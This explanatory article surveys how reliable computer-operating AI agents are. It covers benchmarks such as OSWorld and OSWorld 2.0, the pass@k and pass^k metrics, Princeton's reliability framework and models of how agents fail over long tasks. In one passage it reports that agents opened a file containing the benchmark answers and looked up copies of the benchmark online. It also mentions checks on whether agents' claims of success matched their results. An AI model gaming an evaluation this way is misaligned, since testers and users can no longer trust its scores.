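# The reliability of AI agents that operate computers, and whether human feedback and selection among samples can repair it

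## How a computer-operating agent works and how it is tested

A computer-use agent is a language model and the program around it, which together carry out tasks on a computer by clicking, typing or running commands. The user gives the agent a goal in ordinary words, such as filing an expense claim or tidying a spreadsheet, and it works in the same windows, menus and files a person would use. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples, and OpenClaw is an open-source one.

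Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. On OSWorld, a widely used benchmark from 2024, the leading systems now pass nearly nine in ten tasks. They finish fewer than half on its successor, OSWorld 2.0, where a typical task takes a skilled person more than an hour and a half.

### One short task, step by step

Suppose an agent is asked to change the column heading "Qty" to "Quantity" in an open spreadsheet and save the file. The language model cannot do this alone, because it only takes in text and images and outputs text. The program around the model, called the harness, gives it observations, executes the actions it outputs and sets the limits on the work.

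The harness first takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction and a list of permitted actions. The model usually outputs a little reasoning followed by an action in a fixed format, such as a left click 212 pixels across and 187 down, where the "Qty" cell is. The harness moves the pointer there, clicks, waits a moment for the screen to settle and takes another screenshot, which shows a border around the cell. One step consists of observing the screen, choosing an action and executing it.

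In the second step, the model outputs an instruction to type "Quantity" and press Enter, and in the third it outputs Ctrl+S. If the file is in Microsoft's format and the program is LibreOffice Calc, a dialog box may open with a choice of formats. The new screenshot shows the box, so in the fourth step the model outputs a click on the button that keeps the current format. In the fifth observation the box is gone, so the model signals that the task is done and the harness stops.

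An attempt is one complete run, from the starting state until the agent stops. A trajectory is the record of an attempt as a sequence of observations and actions. An agent that stopped one step earlier would have left "Quantity" on the screen but "Qty" in the file, which matters a lot for scoring.

### What the harness and the sampling settings change

Harnesses differ in what they show the model. *Agent S* (2024), an early open framework, used both a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen. Operating systems provide this list for tools such as screen readers. By contrast, every model worked from screenshots when *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested seven model families.

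They also differ in the permitted actions. In those tests the Claude models acted through Anthropic's computer-use tool, while the other models wrote short pieces of code for pyautogui, a Python library that moves the mouse and presses keys. The harness in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) combines clicks and keystrokes with shell commands, the typed instructions of a terminal. With a shell, an agent can do the spreadsheet task without the mouse, using a few lines of Python to open the file, change the heading and save it. In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, GPT-5.5 used 78% of its budget on code, programming interfaces and file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its budget about evenly between such operations and the graphical interface.

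A harness may also let the model request several actions at once. This batching cut Claude Opus 4.8's steps per task from about 190 to 103, and its share of completed tasks rose from 18.5% to 20.6%. For Opus 4.7, the share rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, a gain of four or five tasks out of 108, so luck may account for some of it. Still, an agent's score depends on the harness as well as the model.

Memory is a further problem in long attempts. The model retains nothing from one step to the next unless the harness supplies it again, and a long trajectory eventually exceeds what the model can take in. The usual solution is compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch page for that model, that each compaction can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. Its Codex harness now offers an experimental alternative in which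 the model keeps notes and can search the earlier record.

Chance enters through the way a model produces text. It builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each next token it computes a score for every candidate. A sampling rule then converts the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random. If candidate *i* has score *z_i*, its probability is

exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*),

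where *T* is the sampling temperature. Take three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and suppose for simplicity that each stands for a different click. At a temperature of 1 their chances are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the first candidate's chance climbs to about 87%, and as the temperature approaches zero the draw settles on it every time. A real action takes several tokens and an attempt may take hundreds of actions, so at ordinary temperatures two attempts at the same task have many opportunities to diverge.

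### Checkers and judges

A checker is a program written for one task that inspects the final state of the computer and returns pass or fail. For the spreadsheet, it would open the saved file, read the heading and compare it with "Quantity". An agent that saved the correct heading passes whether it clicked through the interface or ran a Python script. The agent that left the format box open fails, even if its last screenshot looks convincing.

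A judge is a model that rates actions or trajectories, or picks the best of several, without access to the checker. For example, a judge might read the five screenshots of the spreadsheet attempt and estimate whether the agent had saved the file. This is less reliable than inspecting the file directly, but people who give their own work to an agent rarely have a checker, so a judge or a person has to pick the best attempt.

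Judges can also show where an attempt went wrong, which a single pass or fail result cannot. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used model judges, grounded in more than 67,000 human annotations, to decide which subgoals an agent fulfilled. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% under this scheme, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark of 369 tasks in real applications, including the LibreOffice suite, the Chrome browser and the image editor GIMP. For each task, one script sets up the computer and another checks the state in which the agent leaves it.

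Most of the tasks are short, with the median taking a person roughly two minutes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, gives the example of filling the background layer of an image with green. By its count, only about 12% of the tasks need more than 20 steps, and 5% need more than 50. One task that takes 104 steps requires the agent to mark students' multiple-choice papers and enter the detailed scores in a spreadsheet.

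XLANG Lab, the group behind the OSWorld benchmark, addressed more than 300 issues in 2025 and released the result as OSWorld-Verified. The issues included websites that had changed since the tasks were written, ambiguous instructions, and evaluation scripts that were not robust. Two published scores may still rest on slightly different sets of tasks, because XLANG Lab, on its *OSWorld* page, lets testers leave out eight Google Drive tasks that are prone to set-up problems and report on the other 361.

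The best scores on OSWorld-Verified are close to the maximum. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results dated 7 August, lists Intelligence-Indeed Agent first at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% using only screenshots and at most 100 steps per task. From these scores alone, one could reasonably conclude that operating a desktop is a nearly solved problem.

### OSWorld 2.0

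XLANG Lab and its collaborators thought that conclusion was wrong, so they built a second benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, and released it in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, about 48 times the median for the original. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls (individual requests to the harness to do something) per task, compared with about 30 on the first benchmark.

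The extra length comes from steps that depend on one another. In one task, the agent must submit a reimbursement claim through an old-fashioned company portal. It has to read the guidelines, find the right amount in messy receipts, match the receipts to e-mails and bank records, and get an employee's details from a previous report. A new e-mail may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user. Another language model plays the user, with a limited set of facts about the task.

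A single pass or fail would discard a lot of information about work like this, so tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each, and the checker tests the final state against all of them. Full completion, called binary completion in the benchmark, is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. Partial credit is the average score across tasks when each passed checkpoint earns points. Most checkpoints are ordinary tests of files and application states, but a model within the checker decides 11.53% of the total score, for questions such as whether an e-mail suits its context. The model uses yes-or-no checklists that the designers validated on answers known to be right or wrong.

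The designers also looked for ways the scoring could go wrong. If a task calls for the shortest walking route and the checker tests only the waypoints, a driving route would earn credit. A rigid comparison can also reject a correct answer over harmless formatting. To find such faults before release, two people worked through each task from start to finish, and several strong agents then attempted it.

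At the June release, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with 20.6% full completion and 54.8% partial credit, using batched actions, its highest reasoning setting and a budget of 500 steps. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, and raising its budget from 150 steps to 500 made almost no difference. Task length had a much larger effect. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

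The gap between the two numbers arises partly because an agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task. An agent with an independent 97% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete the whole task only 44% of the time. But real checkpoints are not that independent. If they were, an agent with a 54.8% chance of passing each one would complete almost no tasks, and Opus 4.8 completed a fifth of them. It evidently finished some workflows while falling far short on others.

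### Scores at the end of 2026

Both numbers have risen quickly since June, but most headline figures include partial credit. Steel, which runs a public leaderboard of agent results, lists Sai, an agent from the company Simular, at 73% with partial credit and 28.25% for full completion. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reported a "73% success rate" and wrongly took this to mean that Sai could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human intervention.

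The systems for which Steel gives both numbers include these:

| System | Who ran the test | Partial credit | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Benchmark's authors | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's authors | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.25% |
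| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

Sai ranks second in the table on partial credit but fourth on full completion, so the choice of measure can change which agent looks better. Full completion matters more to somebody who wants the expense claim filed. Fable 5.1's 41.7% is the highest figure, but Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading for that run. Muse Spark's 32.0% is the highest without such changes.

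The newest scores are higher still, but they also include partial credit. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, it scores 89.3% on the offline set of a later version, OSWorld 2.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%. A partial-credit score sets only an upper limit on the full-completion rate. An agent could average 89.3% by completing that share of the tasks and scoring nothing on the rest, or by falling slightly short on every task. Based on the pattern in the table above, Fable 5.2's full-completion rate seems likely to be higher than Fable 5.1's 41.7% but well below 89.3%.

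Comparisons across versions are even less reliable. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline subset of the August release of OSWorld 2.0, seven points below the same model's score in Anthropic's table. The difference must come from the benchmark version or the run settings.

Fable 5's 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified is the share of tasks it passed in a single run. Even if that score is sound, one run cannot show whether the agent would pass the same tasks again, so researchers also use pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed.

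Agents are often able to do a task but don't succeed every time. Developers and researchers propose two remedies, human feedback and selection among several sampled actions or attempts. The question is how much each can make agents more reliable.

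## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

A score such as 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified is an estimate of pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the benchmark's tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. Both equal pass@1 when *k* is 1. As *k* increases, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

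Pass@k comes from code generation, where Chen and colleagues used it in 2021 to evaluate models. A programmer can generate 100 candidate programs, run the tests on each and keep one that passes, so a single success is enough. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. A real customer-service agent gets the same refund request from many people. If it approves the refund for three of them and refuses two others, the company has a consistency problem that pass@k would hide.

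### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Suppose a tester runs an agent *n* times on one task and it succeeds *c* times. The estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. In other words, it is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs, there are ten possible groups of three runs, and four of those groups contain no failure. The estimate of pass^3 is therefore 40%.

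The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of groups of *k* trials that include at least one success. There is only one failure here, so every group of three includes a success and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

Cubing the observed success rate instead, which would give 51%, overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky result raises the cube more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. Raising a whole benchmark's average score to the kth power can be far more misleading, because tasks differ in difficulty. The tester has to estimate pass^k for each task first and then average the estimates.

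### Two agents with the same score

Imagine two agents and ten tasks. Agent A always solves four of the tasks, solves another four half the time and never solves the last two. Agent B solves every task 60% of the time. Assuming that attempts are independent, their results are:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass^2 | 50% | 36% |
| pass^5 | 41% | 8% |
| pass^10 | 40% | 0.6% |
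| pass@2 | 70% | 84% |
| pass@5 | 79% | 99% |
| pass@10 | 80% | 99.99% |

A's pass^k levels off at 40% because four tasks never fail, while B's is 0.6 multiplied by itself *k* times and heads for zero.

This matters to somebody deciding what to delegate. After enough runs, A's user can hand over the four safe tasks, do the two impossible ones personally and check the agent's work on the four mixed tasks, which it solves in some attempts and fails in others. All of B's tasks are mixed, so its user has no sensible way to divide the work with the agent and has to check all ten results, of which four will be wrong on average.

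That argument depends on having enough runs. With three runs per task, B would pass all three on 22% of its tasks, so about two of the ten would look safe when they aren't. With five runs, B would still pass every run on 8% of its tasks.

B's one advantage is that it gains more from selection among repeated attempts. With ten attempts per task and a reliable way to recognise a successful one, B would reach almost 100% and A only 80%. Pass@k is the highest success rate that selection among *k* finished attempts can achieve. More sampling can't help with the two tasks that A never solves, so fixing those requires changing what the agent can do.

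### The Princeton framework

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) argue that reliability involves more than repeated success. They draw on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to split reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure these with twelve metrics, each scaled from 0 to 1.

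**Consistency** is closest to pass^k. If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This equals 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they split evenly. Agent A scores 0.6 on average and B scores 0.04. A scores 1 on the two tasks it never solves. The group designed the measure this way to separate consistency from ability, so a high score does not necessarily mean that an agent succeeds.

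Other consistency metrics compare runs by their mix of action types, the order of their actions, and their use of resources such as time and money. The order metric counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of actions into another. The resource metric uses exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the types of resource.

**Robustness** is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. The changes are faults in the agent's tools, different data formats and interfaces, and rewordings of the instructions. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when the tester rewords its instructions has a prompt robustness of 0.75.

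**Predictability** depends on how confident the agent says it is after finishing a task. Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If B reported 60% confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help the user decide which results to check. The overall predictability score is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

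**Safety** is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. The overall reliability score is the plain average of the other three dimensions. The group leaves safety out because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

The first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version covers 15, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent attempted each task five times, with the sampling temperature set to zero where the model supported it. The group also injected tool faults with a probability of 0.2 and tried five rewordings of each instruction.

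The tasks came from τ-bench and from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The group used 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. It excluded the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Neither benchmark consists of desktop tasks. The agents worked through tool calls and code, so the results don't measure any inconsistency that comes from reading a screen and clicking on it.

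Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that reliability rose less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases, with moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of an agent with 71.1% accuracy.

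Calibration improved clearly in recent models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. Most agents handled tool faults well, but several lost accuracy when the instructions were merely reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task. Agents tended to take similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order.

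### Corrections and objections

The original formula for outcome consistency was wrong. It divided one estimate of the variance by another that was always smaller for mixed results, so any task with both successes and failures got a score below zero, which the program raised to zero. Four successes in five runs scored 0, while the corrected formula gives 0.36. *New Paper*, in which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announced the study, reported a range of 30% to 75%. Because of the mistake, those figures were in effect the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. On the corrected dashboard, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87.

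The final version also closed some leaks in GAIA. Agents had been able to open a file that contained the answers, and some looked up copies of the benchmark online. As of November 2026, the dashboard still listed 15 agents and did not include later models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The corrected formula still scores inconsistent agents too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at a task exactly half the time should score 0 on it, but five runs can't split evenly, so its score is always above 0 and averages 0.2 over many such tests. Agent B would average about 0.23 instead of 0.04. The Princeton group chose the formula to describe the runs they observed, which is reasonable, but the scores are not good estimates of how consistent an agent would be over more runs.

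Comparing the two trends is also misleading because some of the gap between them comes from their scales. Every agent on the dashboard scores at least 0.84 for robustness, so even a weak agent starts with fairly high overall reliability, which has less room to rise than accuracy does. The results for discrimination on GAIA don't depend on that comparison, and they seem to me the more worrying part of the study.

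A more basic objection is that agents will become reliable as they become more accurate, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in the limit, but reply that current agents are far from it and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. For high-stakes autonomous work, they think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being an issue. Even the lower figure is hard to check, because a tester would need about 3,000 successes in a row to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time.

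Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use, and an agent that reaches the right result by different routes may be better at getting around obstacles. The group suggests leaving out the metrics for action sequences in such cases. They also acknowledge that they used only one harness per benchmark, that they relied on a language model to judge safety, and that testing at a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use.

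### Repeated runs on longer work

Some evidence comes from work closer to what people do on a computer. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, October 2026) used 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in 11 fields. Scripts grade the agents' output against reference work by experts. The researchers took 50 of the tasks, ran five agents five times on each, and counted how often the result changed between pass, partial credit and fail.

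| Agent's model | Tasks whose result changed over five runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |

In a larger set of runs, Sonnet 4.6 passed 12 of 87 tasks every time, another 12 only sometimes, and the other 63 never. Its pass@5 was 27.6%, its pass@1 19.3% and its pass^5 13.8%. If every task had had the same 19.3% chance of success, pass^5 would have been about 0.03%. So Sonnet is much more like Agent A than Agent B. It got the same result every time on most tasks, but of the 24 it passed at least once, it passed half inconsistently.

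These percentages are not very stable. Sonnet's result changed on 25.3% of the 87 tasks in the larger set, but on 46% of the 50 tasks drawn from it. A random draw of 50 should have contained about 13 tasks whose result changed, and Sediqin and colleagues found 23. They attribute the difference to the small sample of five runs. The gap looks large for chance alone, so I wouldn't rule out an unnoticed change between the two sets of runs.

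The share of changeable tasks also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds at a task 95% of the time has a 23% chance of failing at least once in five runs, and the chance grows with every extra run. The shares are therefore not directly comparable between studies that use different numbers of runs.

Sediqin and colleagues repeated the exercise with public results from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. Depending on the agent, 27.3% to 42.4% of tasks passed in some of five runs and failed in others. Claude Fable 5.1, a recent and very capable model, passed 43 tasks in the run that counted as its recorded result, but only 22 of those, about half, in all five runs.

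A single benchmark run can still give a fair estimate of an agent's average score. In the Agents' Last Exam tests, repeating the runs changed the average over all tasks by 0.03 or less for every agent, because lucky passes and unlucky failures roughly cancelled out. But a single run can be a poor guide to which tasks the agent will complete next time, and users need to know that to decide which tasks to give it.

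The study also asked whether recorded passes deserved belief for other reasons. The researchers re-ran the grading code, looked for evidence that the agent had worked out its answer, and compared its claims of success with the result. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench cleared these checks and the stability check. This is a strict standard, since a pass counts against the agent if nobody can re-run the grader. Without such cases, the share on Agents' Last Exam rises from 22.6% to 25.7%. (The next section deals with wrong verdicts by checkers.)

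### A script that beats the agent it copies

Repeating a task shows how much the agent varies when everything else stays the same, but not whether it would cope if something else changed. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a script of about one megabyte. The script replays the clicks and keystrokes recorded from one successful attempt at each task, without ever taking a screenshot.

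On OSWorld, the script that copied Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71.1%, compared with 70.6% for the model itself. On MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, a script that copied Gemini 3 Pro scored 41.5%, compared with the model's 32.7%, though the researchers could use only 96 of the 201 tasks.

The reason is easy to follow. Say an agent has probability *p* of solving a task, and the researchers record *k* independent attempts. The script has a success to copy unless all the attempts fail, so it has one with probability

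1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If the task always starts from the same state and the computer always responds in the same way, the copied actions will work again. The script's expected score is then exactly the agent's pass@k, both on each task and averaged over the benchmark. With enough recordings, a script can approach 100% on any fixed benchmark where the agent has some chance of succeeding at every task. A script made from ten recordings per task of Agent B, whose success rate is 60%, would score 99.99%.

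Pass^k doesn't detect that the script would be useless if somebody moved a window. Barring small glitches in the environment, the script does the same thing every time, so it passes the same tasks on every run and its pass^k is as high as its pass@1. Its outcome consistency would also be almost perfect. By these measures, it is more reliable than the model it came from.

D'Oro and colleagues conclude that pass@k is the wrong measure for computer use altogether. They argue that a failed program can be discarded, whereas a failed attempt on a computer has already changed files or sent messages, and that in practice the first attempt has to work. I think they are right to criticize pass@k as a headline score. But when the harness can reset the computer or run each attempt on a separate copy, it is possible to choose among several attempts, and pass@k is still the right upper bound on the success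 rate that choosing could achieve.

### Changing the starting state

D'Oro and colleagues propose varying the task as a remedy. Their benchmark, DigiWorld, has 15 purpose-built Android apps and 387 task templates, such as sending a given amount of money to a given person. The tester can change the amount and the recipient, the data already in the app, the colours and layout, and the screen where the agent starts. Together these give more than 3.2 million configurations.

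With that many combinations, some will make no sense. The account may hold too little money for the transfer, or the task may be complete before the agent starts. DigiWorld's software looks for and removes these cases before any agent takes the test, because an impossible task would otherwise look like the agent's failure.

On DigiWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7% and the script that copied it scored 6.9%. The script's few successes came from tasks like logging out, where the button stays in the same place.

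Opus 4.6's success rate differed by an average of 16 percentage points between configurations that differed only in visual theme. The average difference was 14 points when only the starting screen changed and 17 when only the data changed. Some of this must be chance, because the calculation averages absolute differences, so random variation can't cancel out. Still, a change of colours shouldn't matter much to a dependable agent. The tests used phone apps, so the size of the effect on a desktop could be quite different.

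### How uncertain the scores are

If an agent succeeds in all three of its test runs, the usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a success rate of 100% with no margin of error, which is far more certainty than three runs justify. The margin depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the observed success rate, so it is zero whenever every run succeeds or every run fails. In simulations by D'Oro and colleagues with three runs per configuration, the formula's intervals contained the true success rate only 25% of the time.

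They recommend the Wilson interval, an older alternative that stayed close to 95% in the same test. For an agent that succeeds in all of *n* runs, its lower end is *n* / (*n* + 3.84). Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%, five out of five with 57%, and 20 out of 20 with 84%.

The score for a whole benchmark is uncertain because the agent's behavior is partly random and because the tester has tried only some configurations and some kinds of task. The bootstrap is a common way to estimate the margin of error. A program draws new samples from the existing results many times, recalculates the score for each sample and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the scores, but it is difficult to decide what to redraw.

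The researchers tested this on simulated results, where they knew the true score. According to AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a write-up of D'Oro's talk on the work, the simulation had 15 apps with eight task templates each, 27 configurations per template and three runs of each configuration. Redrawing only the runs gave intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Redrawing the configurations as well raised the share to 56%, and redrawing the templates too raised it to about 95%.

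The narrowest intervals estimate how the agent would do if it took exactly the same test again. Most users want to know how it will do on their own work, which isn't in the benchmark, so they need the widest intervals. On DigiWorld, the widest intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped, and the researchers could not tell which was better.

Testing this way takes a lot of computation. Running each of DigiWorld's 387 templates 20 times means 7,740 runs per model, which D'Oro and colleagues say takes a few hours on many machines at once. Running each OSWorld 2.0 task 20 times would mean only 2,160 runs, but at the 318 tool calls that Claude Opus 4.7 averaged per task, those runs would need nearly 700,000 calls. They would still test each task from just one starting state.

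## How a single attempt goes wrong

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the task. Over 30 steps, roughly the average on OSWorld, it succeeds 74% of the time (0.99^30). Over 318 steps, Claude Opus 4.7's average on OSWorld 2.0, the same agent succeeds 4% of the time.

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten. Only one step in a thousand is then fatal, and it completes 318 steps 73% of the time. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step, *r* the share of errors the agent repairs and *n* the number of steps, the chance of success is

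(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*.

Repairing 90% of errors therefore helps as much as making 90% fewer. The formula assumes that repairs take no extra steps, but this makes little difference here. The agent makes about three errors in 318 steps, and if each repair took five extra steps, its success rate would still be about 72%.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that when errors are rare, the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate is inversely proportional to its error rate per step. An agent that makes a fatal error on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If the rate falls to 0.1%, that rises to 693 steps, though a test of single steps would show only a small improvement, from 99% success to 99.9%.

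This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally likely to go wrong, and that any unrepaired error makes the task fail. None of these assumptions is quite true. A click on an empty part of the screen usually does no harm, and an agent that has misread the instructions may get many steps wrong for the same reason.

Even so, the formula comes close to real scores. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks when it took one action per step. If 0.62% of steps contained a fatal error, the formula would give that completion rate for 318-step tasks and 83% for 30-step tasks. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the leading models score 79 to 83% on the original benchmark. Two averages are too few to establish the formula, but longer tasks could explain the fall in scores even if the individual steps are no harder.

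### Is the risk of failure constant?

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar model to data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning, and estimated how long each takes a person.

Ord's model has a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute is the same however far it has got. Time here is how long a person would need to do the work. Each agent has a half-life *T*, the length of task it completes half the time, and its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*T*). Doubling the length therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

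The model predicts that the longest task an agent can do with 80% success is 0.32 times as long as the longest it can do with 50% success. METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. For 99% success, the predicted length is about 1/70 of the length at 50%, or less than a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. But he hadn't run a formal statistical test, and people did better than the model predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that were an hour and a half long. From that, the model predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

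*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that models' performance also comes close to an exponential curve on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. Long chains of subtasks seem less plausible there, because the problems often depend on finding one good simplification. A good exponential fit is therefore only weak evidence about what happens inside an attempt.

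*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* models METR's data without assuming subtasks. It treats an attempt like a chess match between the agent and the task, with longer tasks as stronger opponents. In the simplest version, the chance of success is *T*/(*T* + *t*), where *t* is the task's length and *T* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with an even chance on one-hour tasks would then complete 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under Ord's model. The 80% length would be a quarter of the 50% length, which happens to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than Ord's model does.

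If an agent fails at long tasks because small errors accumulate, catching them one at a time should make those tasks feasible. But if long tasks are harder as a whole, the agent may need abilities that checking would not supply.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted a new analysis that fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*). Here *s* sets the time scale, and the risk of failure falls during a task if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On this reading, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

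That conclusion doesn't follow from the curve, as Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed. Imagine that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks on average. A constant risk would imply 49% for two-hour tasks and 24% for four-hour tasks, but the true averages are 53% and 36%. The risk seems to fall because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy kind. (Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

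Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If the risk is constant during a task, an agent is as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass a two-hour task once. In the example, both chances are 53%, averaged over the two kinds of task. If the risk rose during a task, agents would pass fewer than 53% of the two-hour tasks.

Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. Comparisons between separate batches of runs pointed to a rising risk for the five strongest models in METR's older data. The newer data were less clear. Three of five models showed the same pattern, but none of ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

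The test also relies on some assumptions that the data can't verify, including that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If long tasks are disproportionately hard for agents, the risk will seem to rise even if errors don't compound. To address this, Zhao suggests testing the same task at several lengths.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of four lengths, in 23,392 attempts. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones, then levelled off at 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones. For most of the models, the drop from short to medium tasks was steeper than independent errors would produce. The paper attributes this to agents persisting with a mistake once they have made it. But if one unrepaired error is enough to fail a task, further errors make no difference, so persistence could lower the success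 rate only by preventing repairs that the agent would otherwise have made.

OSWorld-Pro, the benchmark of subgoals built by Yi Dong's team at NVIDIA, allows a rough check on desktop work. Its 305 tasks have 9.2 subgoals each on average, and an agent must complete the earlier ones before it can go on. If an agent has a 97% chance at each of nine subgoals and gets no further after a failure, it will complete 76% of tasks and 86% of all subgoals. Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% and 85.6%, almost exactly what a constant risk predicts. (It did better on OSWorld, where most tasks have only one subgoal.)

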